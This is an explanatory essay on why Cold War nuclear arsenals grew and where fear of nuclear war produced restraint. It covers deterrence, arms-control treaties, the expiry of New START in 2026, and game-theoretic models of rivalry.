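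McNamara examined whether the United States could escape this condition. Defences and extra missiles costing about $28 billion to $36 billion over ten years might reduce American deaths in a Soviet first strike to between 50 and 95 million, but the Soviet Union could undo much of the benefit by adding missiles of its own at lower cost. He concluded that no amount of spending could provide almost complete protection.

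### Why the arsenals went far beyond it

In 1967 the United States had 31,255 warheads. Cautious planning explains some of the difference between that number and 400. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech of September 1967, McNamara said that a country must assume a "worst plausible case" and be able to cope with it. He admitted that the United States would not have built so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. But American forces on alert at the time carried more than 2,200 weapons, only a small part of the 31,255.

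Military targets explain much more. Leitenberg (2026) points out that the number of weapons needed to destroy large cities is easy to work out, because cities cannot move and their number is more or less constant. But a government that aims at its rival's missile sites and bomber bases, a strategy called counterforce, will need more weapons every time the rival builds more of them. Tables accompanying the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) allot 510 warheads to cities, 410 to bomber bases and 976, nearly twice the number for cities, to suppressing defences so that bombers could get through.

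Counterforce was meant to limit damage if deterrence failed, since a Soviet missile destroyed on the ground could not hit an American city. But Soviet planners could not tell a force meant for this purpose from one meant to strike first, because both would need the same accurate weapons. McNamara acknowledged this to Johnson when he wrote that the Soviets seemed to view American forces, "as we do theirs, as a potential first strike threat".

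The first unified American war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP-62), shows how far this reasoning could go. Officers at Strategic Air Command completed it in December 1960. At full strength it would have sent more than 3,000 weapons to about 1,000 aim points in the Soviet Union, China and eastern Europe. Eisenhower told his naval aide that what he had learned about the plan frightened the devil out of him, according to the historian David Rosenberg in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983). He still approved it. When the Air Force briefed McNamara on 3 February 1961, he objected that some targets would be hit four to ten times and that the planners had underestimated Soviet casualties, according to the military-history blog Weapons and Warfare.

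The planners assigned several weapons to each target because they wanted to be nearly certain of destroying it. If every weapon has a 60 per cent chance of arriving, one weapon leaves a 40 per cent chance of failure and four leave less than 3 per cent. The fourth weapon reduces the chance of failure by only about four percentage points, but it requires another warhead for every target. The planners also counted mainly blast damage and left out most of the effects of fire and fallout, so they assigned more weapons than they needed to destroy the targets.

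Promises to defend allies required further weapons. By the late 1960s the United States kept about 7,000 warheads in Europe, many of them for battlefield use against a larger Soviet army. In 1958 it was arranging to put Thor and Jupiter missiles there. Wohlstetter thought them too vulnerable to be much use for retaliation, but he accepted the urgent need to respond visibly to the Soviet missiles and restore the allies' confidence. A weapon can reassure an ally even if it would not survive an attack, so the second-strike formula does not limit how many such weapons a government might want.

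The armed services also competed for money and missions. They asked for $50.5 billion for strategic forces in the budget years 1967 to 1971, and McNamara recommended $27.3 billion. The projects he turned down included a new bomber and a new interceptor for the Air Force and a nationwide missile defence for the Army. His choice of doctrine was partly a response to this pressure. In 1962 he had proposed aiming at military forces and sparing cities. *Assured Destruction*, a chapter in *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, describes how he abruptly switched in 1963 to stressing the certain destruction of cities. The new doctrine helped him limit what the services bought, because the Air Force could justify almost any request with a list of military targets but not with a list of cities. It changed their targeting much less, and the war plan still included large numbers of military targets.

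Something similar happened in the Soviet Union, where the main competitors were missile design bureaus. Around 1969 the leadership had to choose between new ICBMs from the rival bureaus of Mikhail Yangel and Vladimir Chelomei. Both men had powerful patrons, and the leadership eventually deployed both designs, which NATO called the SS-17 and SS-19. Former officials told John Hines and his colleagues that the arms industry had used its political influence to deliver more weapons than the armed forces wanted. These officials may have been glad to blame someone else, but their account would help explain why the Soviet stockpile grew so much while the American one shrank.

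Engineers learned to put several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target. The Americans called these MIRVs, short for multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles. McNamara recommended them for the Minuteman III and for Poseidon, the successor to Polaris, partly because he feared that the Soviet Union might build a large missile defence and the United States would need more warheads to get through it. The Soviet Union never built a nationwide defence, but the United States still deployed MIRVs from 1970. Its strategic warheads roughly doubled in number over the decade, even as it retired thousands of battlefield weapons.

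MIRVs also made striking first more attractive. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use up its whole force on 500 silos and leave the victim with 500 missiles. With three warheads per missile, it could attack all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s, which gave American planners good reason to worry about their silos.

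Brodie's argument for deterrence justified a force that could survive an attack and retaliate, and McNamara's table suggests that several hundred deliverable weapons would have been enough. The pressures to build tens of thousands came mainly from preparing to fight a war if deterrence failed, from commitments to allies, and from organisations that wanted their own weapons. Fear of nuclear war explains why neither superpower would give up its arsenal, but it explains much less about why the arsenals grew so large.

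### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, tried to describe arms races mathematically between the world wars. His model has two equations, where *x* and *y* are the armaments of the two countries:

rate of change of *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

rate of change of *y* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Each country builds faster when its rival has more weapons, and *k* and *l* measure how strongly the two countries react. Each builds more slowly when its own weapons are a heavy burden, which *a* and *b* measure. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances or ambitions that would make a country arm even if its rival had no weapons. The race settles down if the burdens outweigh the reactions, meaning *ab* is greater than *kl*. Otherwise, if the two countries have grievances, both arsenals grow without limit.

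If two identical countries have *g* = 10, *a* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.2, each arsenal settles at *g*/(*a* − *k*), which is 100. Suppose both countries become a little more nervous and react 25 per cent more strongly, so that *k* rises to 0.25. Each arsenal then settles at 200, twice as many weapons. At *k* = 0.3, the arsenals never stop growing.

The model captures the security dilemma but leaves out most of what nuclear strategists argued about. It counts a missile in a submarine and a bomber on an open runway equally in *x*, although the missile makes a surprise attack less tempting and the bomber makes it more tempting. It sets no level at which a country has enough weapons to deter the other. It also omits allies, rival services and new inventions, and assumes that neither government thinks ahead. Richardson knew this, and described his equations as an account of what people would do if they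 did not stop to think. The equations also do not fit the warhead counts after 1967, since with fixed coefficients the growing Soviet arsenal should have pushed the American one up.

Shared fear of nuclear war has no clear place in the equations either. Fear raises *k* if it makes a government react more strongly to its rival's weapons, and raises *a* if it makes the government reluctant to own so many dangerous weapons itself. It can do both, and Richardson's model cannot predict which effect will be larger.

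### Deterrence or luck

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, despite crises over Berlin and Cuba and four decades of hostility. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz attributed this mostly to deterrence. Leaders have often started conventional wars because they expected to win quickly and with few losses. Waltz argued that nobody can make that mistake about a nuclear war, so even rash or foolish leaders will be careful. Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that military advantage lost most of its meaning once neither side could do anything to protect itself. Both thought that weapons beyond a secure second-strike force added very little, so neither was defending the size of the arsenals, and Jervis sharply criticized American attempts to gain an advantage.

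John Mueller, another political scientist, doubted that the bomb had made much difference. He thought that memories of the Second World War and general satisfaction with the postwar order would have kept the peace without it. Brodie had already noticed that memories of war might not be enough. He believed that people in the 1930s hated the idea of war more than any earlier generation had, yet another war came anyway. But Mueller's argument weakens Waltz's case even if it is only partly right, because if neither superpower badly wanted to attack, deterrence may have been preventing a war that was already unlikely.

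Scott Sagan raised a different objection in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He argued that large organisations handle the weapons and follow routines that nobody fully understands, however cautious presidents and party leaders may be. In one of his cases, from the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence late on 25 October 1962, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm incorrectly, so the pilots heard the signal to take off. Their interceptors carried nuclear weapons, and they believed a war had started because they had been told there would be no practice alerts. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights and stopped them before they took off.

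If the interceptors had taken off, they would not necessarily have started a war, since their job was to shoot down bombers over North America. But they could have met American bombers, which were also in the air because of the crisis. The alert that may have helped persuade Khrushchev to back down had also sent armed aircraft towards the runway because of a bear. This was Schelling's threat in practice, though nobody had planned the false alarm.

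Benoît Pelopidas, who studies nuclear history, argues that people underrate luck because they assume that explosions were avoided through someone's control over events. Two days after the Duluth alarm, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface near Cuba. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. A Soviet officer on board later recalled that the exhausted captain ordered his crew to prepare it, and that others calmed him down, including Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard. Other veterans doubt that the captain came so close to firing. Even if he did not, the American commanders' skill cannot explain the good outcome, because they did not know about the torpedo.

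People who trust deterrence can reply that none of these incidents led to a nuclear explosion, and that somebody always checked before acting. That may be because the safeguards were deeper than they seemed, or because of luck, such as having a car on a runway and a calm man in a submarine. No one can tell from the records how often the same mistakes would have ended differently.

The long absence of nuclear war does not settle the question either. Schelling observed that surviving one round of Russian roulette is no reason to think it is safe. The 77 years since the first Soviet test are better evidence than one round, but they are still consistent with a wide range of risks. If the risk of nuclear war had been 5 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been about 2 per cent, so the risk was probably lower. The chance would have been 46 per cent at an annual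 risk of 1 per cent, and 93 per cent at 0.1 per cent. The peaceful record is therefore only about twice as likely at an annual risk of 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent.

The real risk certainly varied, and was much higher in October 1962 than in most other months, so these percentages only illustrate how little we can infer from a peaceful record. We cannot tell from that record whether the risk is 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent a year, yet over another 77 years the first would mean a 7 per cent chance of nuclear war and the second a 54 per cent chance.

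## Where fear of nuclear war did produce restraint

Individual decisions are better evidence of the effect of fear than the long absence of nuclear war, because the people who made them often recorded their reasons. Governments held back from using nuclear weapons in wars they were losing, stopped testing them in the open air, abandoned well-advanced programmes, and eventually dismantled most of the warheads they had built. Many of these governments acted out of fear of nuclear war, though seldom for that reason alone.

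### Why nobody has used the bomb since Nagasaki

Deterrence can explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other, but it explains less about their restraint in wars against countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States used no nuclear weapons in the Korean War, when North Korea and China had none and the Soviet Union had few. It also used none in the Vietnam War, which it lost. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that leaders had come to see nuclear use as wrong in itself.

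Some of the best evidence for a taboo against using nuclear weapons comes from men who wanted to get rid of it. The minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, during the Korean War, record that Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. Two years later Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason not to use the weapons on military targets as one would use a bullet, but he never used them. In April 1972 Nixon told his adviser Henry Kissinger, on a White House tape, that he would rather use the nuclear bomb in Vietnam, and Kissinger answered that this would be too much.

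The United States also had practical reasons not to use nuclear weapons. In Korea, American officials doubted they would find suitable targets and wanted to keep their stockpile for a war in Europe. In 1967 four physicists, including Freeman Dyson, concluded in a secret study for the Pentagon that battlefield nuclear weapons would gain the United States little in Vietnam, where the enemy moved in small groups under forest cover. American ports and air bases were much better targets, and the Soviet Union or China might give the enemy nuclear weapons to hit them. Reasoning like this is closer to deterrence than to a taboo.

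Polls also suggest that ordinary Americans feel the taboo less strongly than one might expect from Tannenwald's argument. In 2015, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described an imaginary war with Iran to a sample of Americans. Nearly 60 per cent approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians but avoid an invasion expected to kill 20,000 American soldiers. A president, who would be responsible for the decision, might feel differently. But if the taboo depends mainly on officials' attitudes, a change of officials could weaken it.

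Other countries have sometimes attacked nuclear-armed states, presumably expecting no nuclear reply to a limited war. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Neither Israel nor Britain responded with nuclear weapons.

Fear of retaliation and moral revulsion probably both contributed to restraint. But holding back was also easier for the United States because it had powerful conventional forces and never came close to losing anything vital in Korea or Vietnam. No nuclear state has yet faced a defeat that threatened its survival, so nobody knows whether the taboo against using nuclear weapons would hold if one did.

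### The Cuban missile crisis, the hotline and the test ban

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites being built in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles. He later told his aide Theodore Sorensen that he had put the odds of war between one in three and even. This was only his impression, and Bundy, his national security adviser, came to think the risk of nuclear war had been much smaller. But Kennedy's opinion was the one that mattered at the time. His military chiefs wanted air strikes followed by an invasion, and he kept putting them off. Neither he nor the chiefs knew that the Soviet troops on the island had about a hundred short-range nuclear weapons.

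Khrushchev was frightened as well. On 26 October he wrote to Kennedy that the two of them were pulling on a rope with the knot of war tied in it, and that the harder they pulled, the tighter the knot would become. Two days later he agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba, and privately to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The Jupiters were vulnerable and nearly obsolete, and Polaris submarines could cover the same targets, so removing them did little to weaken the United States militarily.

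Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962 had taken almost twelve hours to reach Kennedy. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, known as the hotline. The agreement required no inspections and neither side had to give up a weapon, so it was easy to make once a crisis had shown the danger of slow messages.

A ban on nuclear tests was harder to agree on. Talks had begun in 1958, largely because of public alarm over fallout, and both sides stopped testing while they talked. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and exploded a 50-megaton bomb the following month. The main obstacle was verifying a ban on underground tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Khrushchev, who suspected that inspectors would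 be spies, offered two or three.

In July 1963 the negotiators dropped underground tests from the proposed ban and reached agreement within two weeks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's borders. A panel of American consultants had proposed relying on the same kind of detection for hydrogen bombs in 1952. Both governments also hoped the treaty would make it harder for China to get the bomb.

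Kennedy won his military chiefs' support for the Partial Test Ban Treaty by promising an ambitious programme of underground tests. The United States conducted about two-thirds of its more than 1,000 tests after signing the treaty, which therefore did far more to reduce fallout than to slow the design of weapons. Fear of war and fallout had persuaded the American and Soviet governments to give up the kind of testing they could most easily replace.

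The Cuban crisis also encouraged the Soviet Union to build more missiles. A Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, reportedly told an American negotiator afterwards that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. Soviet planners had already wanted hundreds of ICBMs before the crisis, so it can't have caused all of the expansion that followed, but it gave Moscow a strong argument against accepting a permanent American lead. Leaders who had become more cautious about going to war could still want more missiles for the next confrontation.

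### Why so few countries built the bomb

Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. The main agreement against the spread of these weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which countries began signing in 1968. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return could have civilian nuclear technology under international inspection.

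The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together at the height of the Vietnam War. Both feared a world with many nuclear states, and the Soviet Union was especially worried about a West German bomb. But the treaty put no limits on their own arsenals beyond a vague promise to negotiate disarmament. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe this as collusion between the superpowers. The treaty is good evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate against a danger, but weaker evidence that they will give up something they want themselves.

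Countries that gave up the bomb did so for very different reasons.

- **Sweden** had studied a bomb since 1945 and could probably have built one in the 1960s. Its opponents argued that the weapons would make Sweden a target in a war between the superpowers. The governing Social Democrats were divided, the armed forces did not want to lose money for aircraft, and many officers expected American help if the Soviet Union attacked. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968.
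- **South Africa** built six bombs in secret, mainly because it feared Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa. Cuba agreed in 1988 to withdraw its troops from Angola, and soon afterwards President F. W. de Klerk ordered the bombs dismantled. He was also trying to end his country's isolation. Some observers suspect that the white government did not want to leave the weapons to a black one.
- **South Korea and Taiwan** stopped secret programmes after the United States, which protected them both, threatened to withdraw its support.
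- **Ukraine** had some 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. It gave them up in return for money, reactor fuel and promises to respect its borders. Russia broke those promises in 2014 and again, on a far larger scale, in 2022.

Sweden is the only one of these cases in which fear of nuclear war clearly made a difference, and even there, cost and the hope of American protection also favoured restraint. South Africa gave up its weapons when it felt safer, rather than out of greater fear of the weapons themselves. The NPT made such decisions easier because a country could give up the bomb with some assurance that its neighbours were doing the same. But the treaty has never bound India, Pakistan or Israel, which refused to sign, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

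### Limits on numbers

In January 1964 President Johnson proposed freezing the number of strategic missiles and bombers on both sides. The Soviet Union refused, since a freeze would have left it far behind. By the end of the decade it had roughly as many ICBMs as the United States, and talks began in 1969. Both sides had understood for years how destructive a war would be, so the most obvious change was that either could now stop without accepting inferiority.

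| Treaty | Signed | Limit on each side | Main method of checking | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972 | Missile launchers frozen at about current numbers | Satellites | Five-year term ended in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | Two missile-defence sites, later one, with 100 interceptors each | Satellites | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT II | 1979 | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 | Satellites | Never entered into force |
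| INF Treaty | 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors and satellites | United States withdrew in 2019, citing a Russian violation |
| START I | 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Inspectors and satellites | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | Inspectors and satellites | Expired in 2026 |

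The first agreements covered what satellites could see. A silo takes months to build and stays in place, so analysts can count silos from photographs, but they can't count the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. SALT I therefore limited launchers but did not restrict MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads. Both sides went on adding strategic warheads while the number of launchers hardly changed.

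In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave nearly all their people undefended, even though both feared nuclear attack. They accepted Robert McNamara's reasoning that extra missiles could overwhelm any defence. The United States also gave up little, since the defences of the time worked poorly and it closed its only missile defence site, in North Dakota, within months of completing it.

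*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that arms control agreements are unusual because the monitoring needed to detect cheating may also reveal where a state's forces are and how to destroy them. Otherwise, both rivals should prefer a deal. If they build 1,000 missiles each, neither may be any stronger relative to the other than if they had built 100 each, but both will have paid for 900 more.

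A simplified version of their model needs only two quantities: *n*, the least monitoring that would reveal cheating in time for the other side to respond, and *s*, the most monitoring a state can allow before its rival learns enough to attack it successfully. A workable deal must include at least *n* and at most *s*, so one is possible only if *n* ≤ *s*. When *n* is larger, the rivals will keep arming even if both want to stop and each knows the other does.

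Their examples include Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein had dismantled most of his banned weapons but obstructed the UN inspectors, partly because he thought that what they learned would help the Americans attack him. American planners reportedly used information from the inspections to choose targets when they bombed Iraq in December 1998. The Baruch Plan's survey of Soviet plants had raised the same problem in 1946.

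Satellites made arms limits easier to verify because each side could count the other's silos without sending inspectors. Second-strike forces also helped. A government with missiles hidden at sea had less to lose if its rival knew where its silos were, because it could still retaliate if they were destroyed. The secure arsenals that deterrence required therefore made it safer to accept limits, though they gave neither side a reason to want low limits.

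Mobile missiles were harder to inspect because their survival depends on staying hidden. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived for years outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors could detect banned missiles at the factory without learning where the permitted ones went. Negotiators can sometimes reduce the conflict between *n* and *s* by choosing what inspectors see.

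Coe and Vaynman's theory fits the test ban very well, since the superpowers banned the explosions they could detect from abroad and left out those that would have required inspectors to visit. It does less to explain limits that nobody monitored. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its battlefield nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships, except for some bombs for aircraft in Europe, and within days Gorbachev promised similar steps. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. Bush worried that the collapsing Soviet Union might lose track of its weapons, and the United States no longer had much use for the ones it was withdrawing because the Cold War was ending.

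### Reagan, Gorbachev and the fears of the 1980s

By the early 1980s many Americans again feared nuclear war. The Nuclear Freeze movement called for both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Perhaps a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and voters in eight states approved freeze proposals that November. President Reagan opposed a freeze because he thought it would lock in Soviet advantages. But in a radio address in April 1982 he said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters he was with them.

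The protests influenced Reagan's arms control proposals more than his weapons programs. In 1981, facing large demonstrations in western Europe, he offered not to deploy American intermediate-range missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Some of his officials liked the offer because they expected Moscow to reject it, which it did. The proposal later became the basis of the 1987 INF Treaty.

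Reagan had also disliked mutual assured destruction long before the Freeze. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for shooting down missiles, including from space. He sincerely hoped it would make nuclear weapons obsolete. Soviet leaders feared it would let the United States attack them without suffering retaliation.

Several events that autumn made the danger feel closer. Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board. On 26 September a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that the alarm was false. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in the exercise Able Archer 83, and the Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

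Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders really thought the exercise might hide an attack. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that the fear had been real and dangerous. Simon Miles, who has worked in East European archives, finds little sign of panic among the top leaders. Reagan's reaction is easier to establish. On 18 November he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that he ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them. In January 1984 he gave a much more conciliatory speech. He was about to run for re-election, and his military buildup was well under way, so fear may not have been his only reason.

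Also in late 1983, Carl Sagan and four colleagues published research on nuclear winter, calculating that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to make temperatures fall sharply across the northern hemisphere. In one of their cases, an attack on cities totalling only 100 megatons was enough. If they were right, a country that launched a successful first strike might freeze and starve even without retaliation. Other modellers soon predicted milder effects, and the Pentagon said the findings supported its existing policies, including missile defence.

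None of this produced an agreement while Reagan's counterparts were Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko. The Soviet delegation walked out of the missile talks in November 1983, when American missiles began to arrive in Europe. Progress came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. In a joint statement after their first summit, in Geneva that November, he and Reagan repeated the sentence from the 1982 address. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the statement with helping create the diplomatic conditions for the INF Treaty and START I.

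The statement was probably more a sign of the change than its cause. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating nuclear weapons, but the talks collapsed over the Strategic Defense Initiative. Both wanted to escape the danger of nuclear war, but Reagan saw missile defence as the way to do it, while Gorbachev thought it made the danger worse. Sakharov and others urged Gorbachev to stop making the INF Treaty conditional on limits to missile defence, and the two leaders reached the treaty only after he did so.

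Gorbachev said in a 2000 interview that knowing about nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to him. The Chernobyl explosion in April 1986 also shook him. But he had other strong reasons to want arms cuts, since military spending heavily burdened a stagnating economy and he needed calmer relations abroad to carry out reforms. He was also less afraid of an American attack than earlier Soviet leaders. According to his aide Anatoly Chernyaev, he believed that nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this raised *s*, and Gorbachev accepted inspections that every previous Soviet leader had refused. The Americans had demanded the right to inspect almost anywhere, but they then retreated because they did not want Soviet inspectors at their own secret sites.

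Fear of nuclear war helped make both Reagan and Gorbachev want agreements, and Reagan's fear was probably stronger and older than his critics realised. But the deepest cuts depended on declining fear of the other side. Fear of the weapons and fear of the rival had usually risen together during the Cold War, but in the late 1980s leaders could grow less afraid of each other while still fearing the weapons.

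### A ban without inspectors

Both superpowers renounced biological weapons, though they kept their nuclear ones. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. His advisers thought germs were unreliable on the battlefield, and a country with hydrogen bombs hardly needed them to deter anyone. They also worried that the research might help poorer countries acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, prohibited countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons.

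The Biological Weapons Convention included no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. From about 1974 much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and other civilian products. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, revealed the scale of the programme when he defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

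Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. That belief was convenient for him, but without inspections he had no good way to test it. The United States did not restart its own programme even when it suspected Soviet cheating after Sverdlovsk, because it had never valued the weapons much. A government can give up a weapon it does not want without knowing what its rival is doing, but the Soviet military wanted biological weapons, and a promise was not enough to stop it.

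### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limits on American and Russian nuclear arsenals for the first time in more than half a century. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying it could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. He probably also wanted leverage, but Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict this objection. Russia also stopped exchanging data, although both sides said they were still keeping to the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

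Putin offered in 2025 to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the Trump administration did not accept. Its senior arms-control official, Thomas DiNanno, said a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate, citing China's growing arsenal and Russia's battlefield weapons. Russia answered that a wider treaty should also include Britain and France.

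China refuses to join because its arsenal is so much smaller. The Soviet Union rejected Johnson's proposed freeze in 1964 for a similar reason. Rough parity later made limits acceptable to both Washington and Moscow. But parity with Russia no longer reassures the United States now that China is catching up, and China has little reason to freeze its arsenal at about a sixth of the American stockpile.

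The day after New START expired, the Kremlin said that American and Russian negotiators had agreed to begin new talks as soon as possible. Its spokesman dismissed a report of an informal six-month extension, saying that any extension would have to be formal (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). The United States wanted a "better" treaty, but six months later there was still no dialogue, and a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

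On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Their declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains no limits on weapons and no date for talks. Putin conceded that it did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the meeting might become a starting point but that there were no grounds to expect formal arms-control talks, whether with the United States alone or with China too, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления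 диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026).

As of 20 November 2026, the United States and Russia had not replaced New START. Their leaders, joined by China's, had publicly agreed about the danger of nuclear war in nearly the same words as Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985. The earlier leaders went on to accept inspectors and destroy missiles under treaties. Their successors lack the political trust and rough balance of forces that helped make those treaties possible.

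The NPT is also under strain. Its members meet about every five years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. They last agreed on one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to a dispute over Iran. Before the talks collapsed, negotiators had removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, as Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports. The treaty still binds its members despite the failed conference, but the non-nuclear members accepted their obligations partly in exchange for a promise of disarmament that the nuclear states are not keeping.

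SIPRI estimates that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier, and had increased the number deployed from 24 to 34 (Channel 24, *Росія та Китай збільшують кількість розгорнутих ядерних боєголовок*). The Pentagon expects China to have 1,000 by the end of the decade (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). Russia and the United States are still dismantling old warheads, but SIPRI predicts that the global total will soon start to rise (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

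In March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would add to its 290 warheads, the country's first increase since at least 1992. He cited Russia's war in Ukraine and doubts about American protection. "To be free, one needs to be feared," he said, as quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Macron unveils expansion of France’s nuclear arsenal*. He denied that France was entering an arms race but said it would no longer publish the size of its arsenal, according to CNews' *Nouvelles têtes nucléaires, sous-marins, missiles, partenariat européen* (2026). If Russia insists on including France in the next treaty, negotiators will need to establish the size of the French arsenal first.

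## When recognising a shared danger changes a rival's best choice

Fear of nuclear war accompanied both the buildup of the 1960s and the treaties of the 1980s, so the same fear can go with very different choices. Game theory helps to explain why. Analysts model each government as a player with a few options, score how good the result of each combination of choices is for each player, and work out each player's best reply to whatever its rival does. A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only its own choice.

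### Three games between rivals

Each table below shows the results for one state, and its rival faces the same table.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, uses building nuclear weapons as an example. Building lowers a state's payoff by 1, and a state that builds alone can take 2 from its rival.

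| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −2 |
| Build | 1 | −1 |

Building is better by 1 in either column. Both states therefore build and end up with −1, when they could have had 0.

In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side does best to hold back if the other holds back, and to race if the other races. The essay's example is deciding whether to strike first when both sides already have the bomb. Attacking a peaceful rival brings retaliation, but attacking one that is about to strike destroys some of the weapons it would have fired.

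| | Rival refrains | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 0 | −5 |
| Strike | −2 | −4 |

This game has two equilibria, one in which both states refrain and one in which both strike. Reassurance can work because a state that trusts its rival to stay peaceful has no reason to attack. It is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, where a state would build even if it were sure its rival would not.

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The worst result comes when neither swerves.

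| | Rival gives way | Rival stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Give way | 0 | −1 |
| Stand firm | 1 | −10 |

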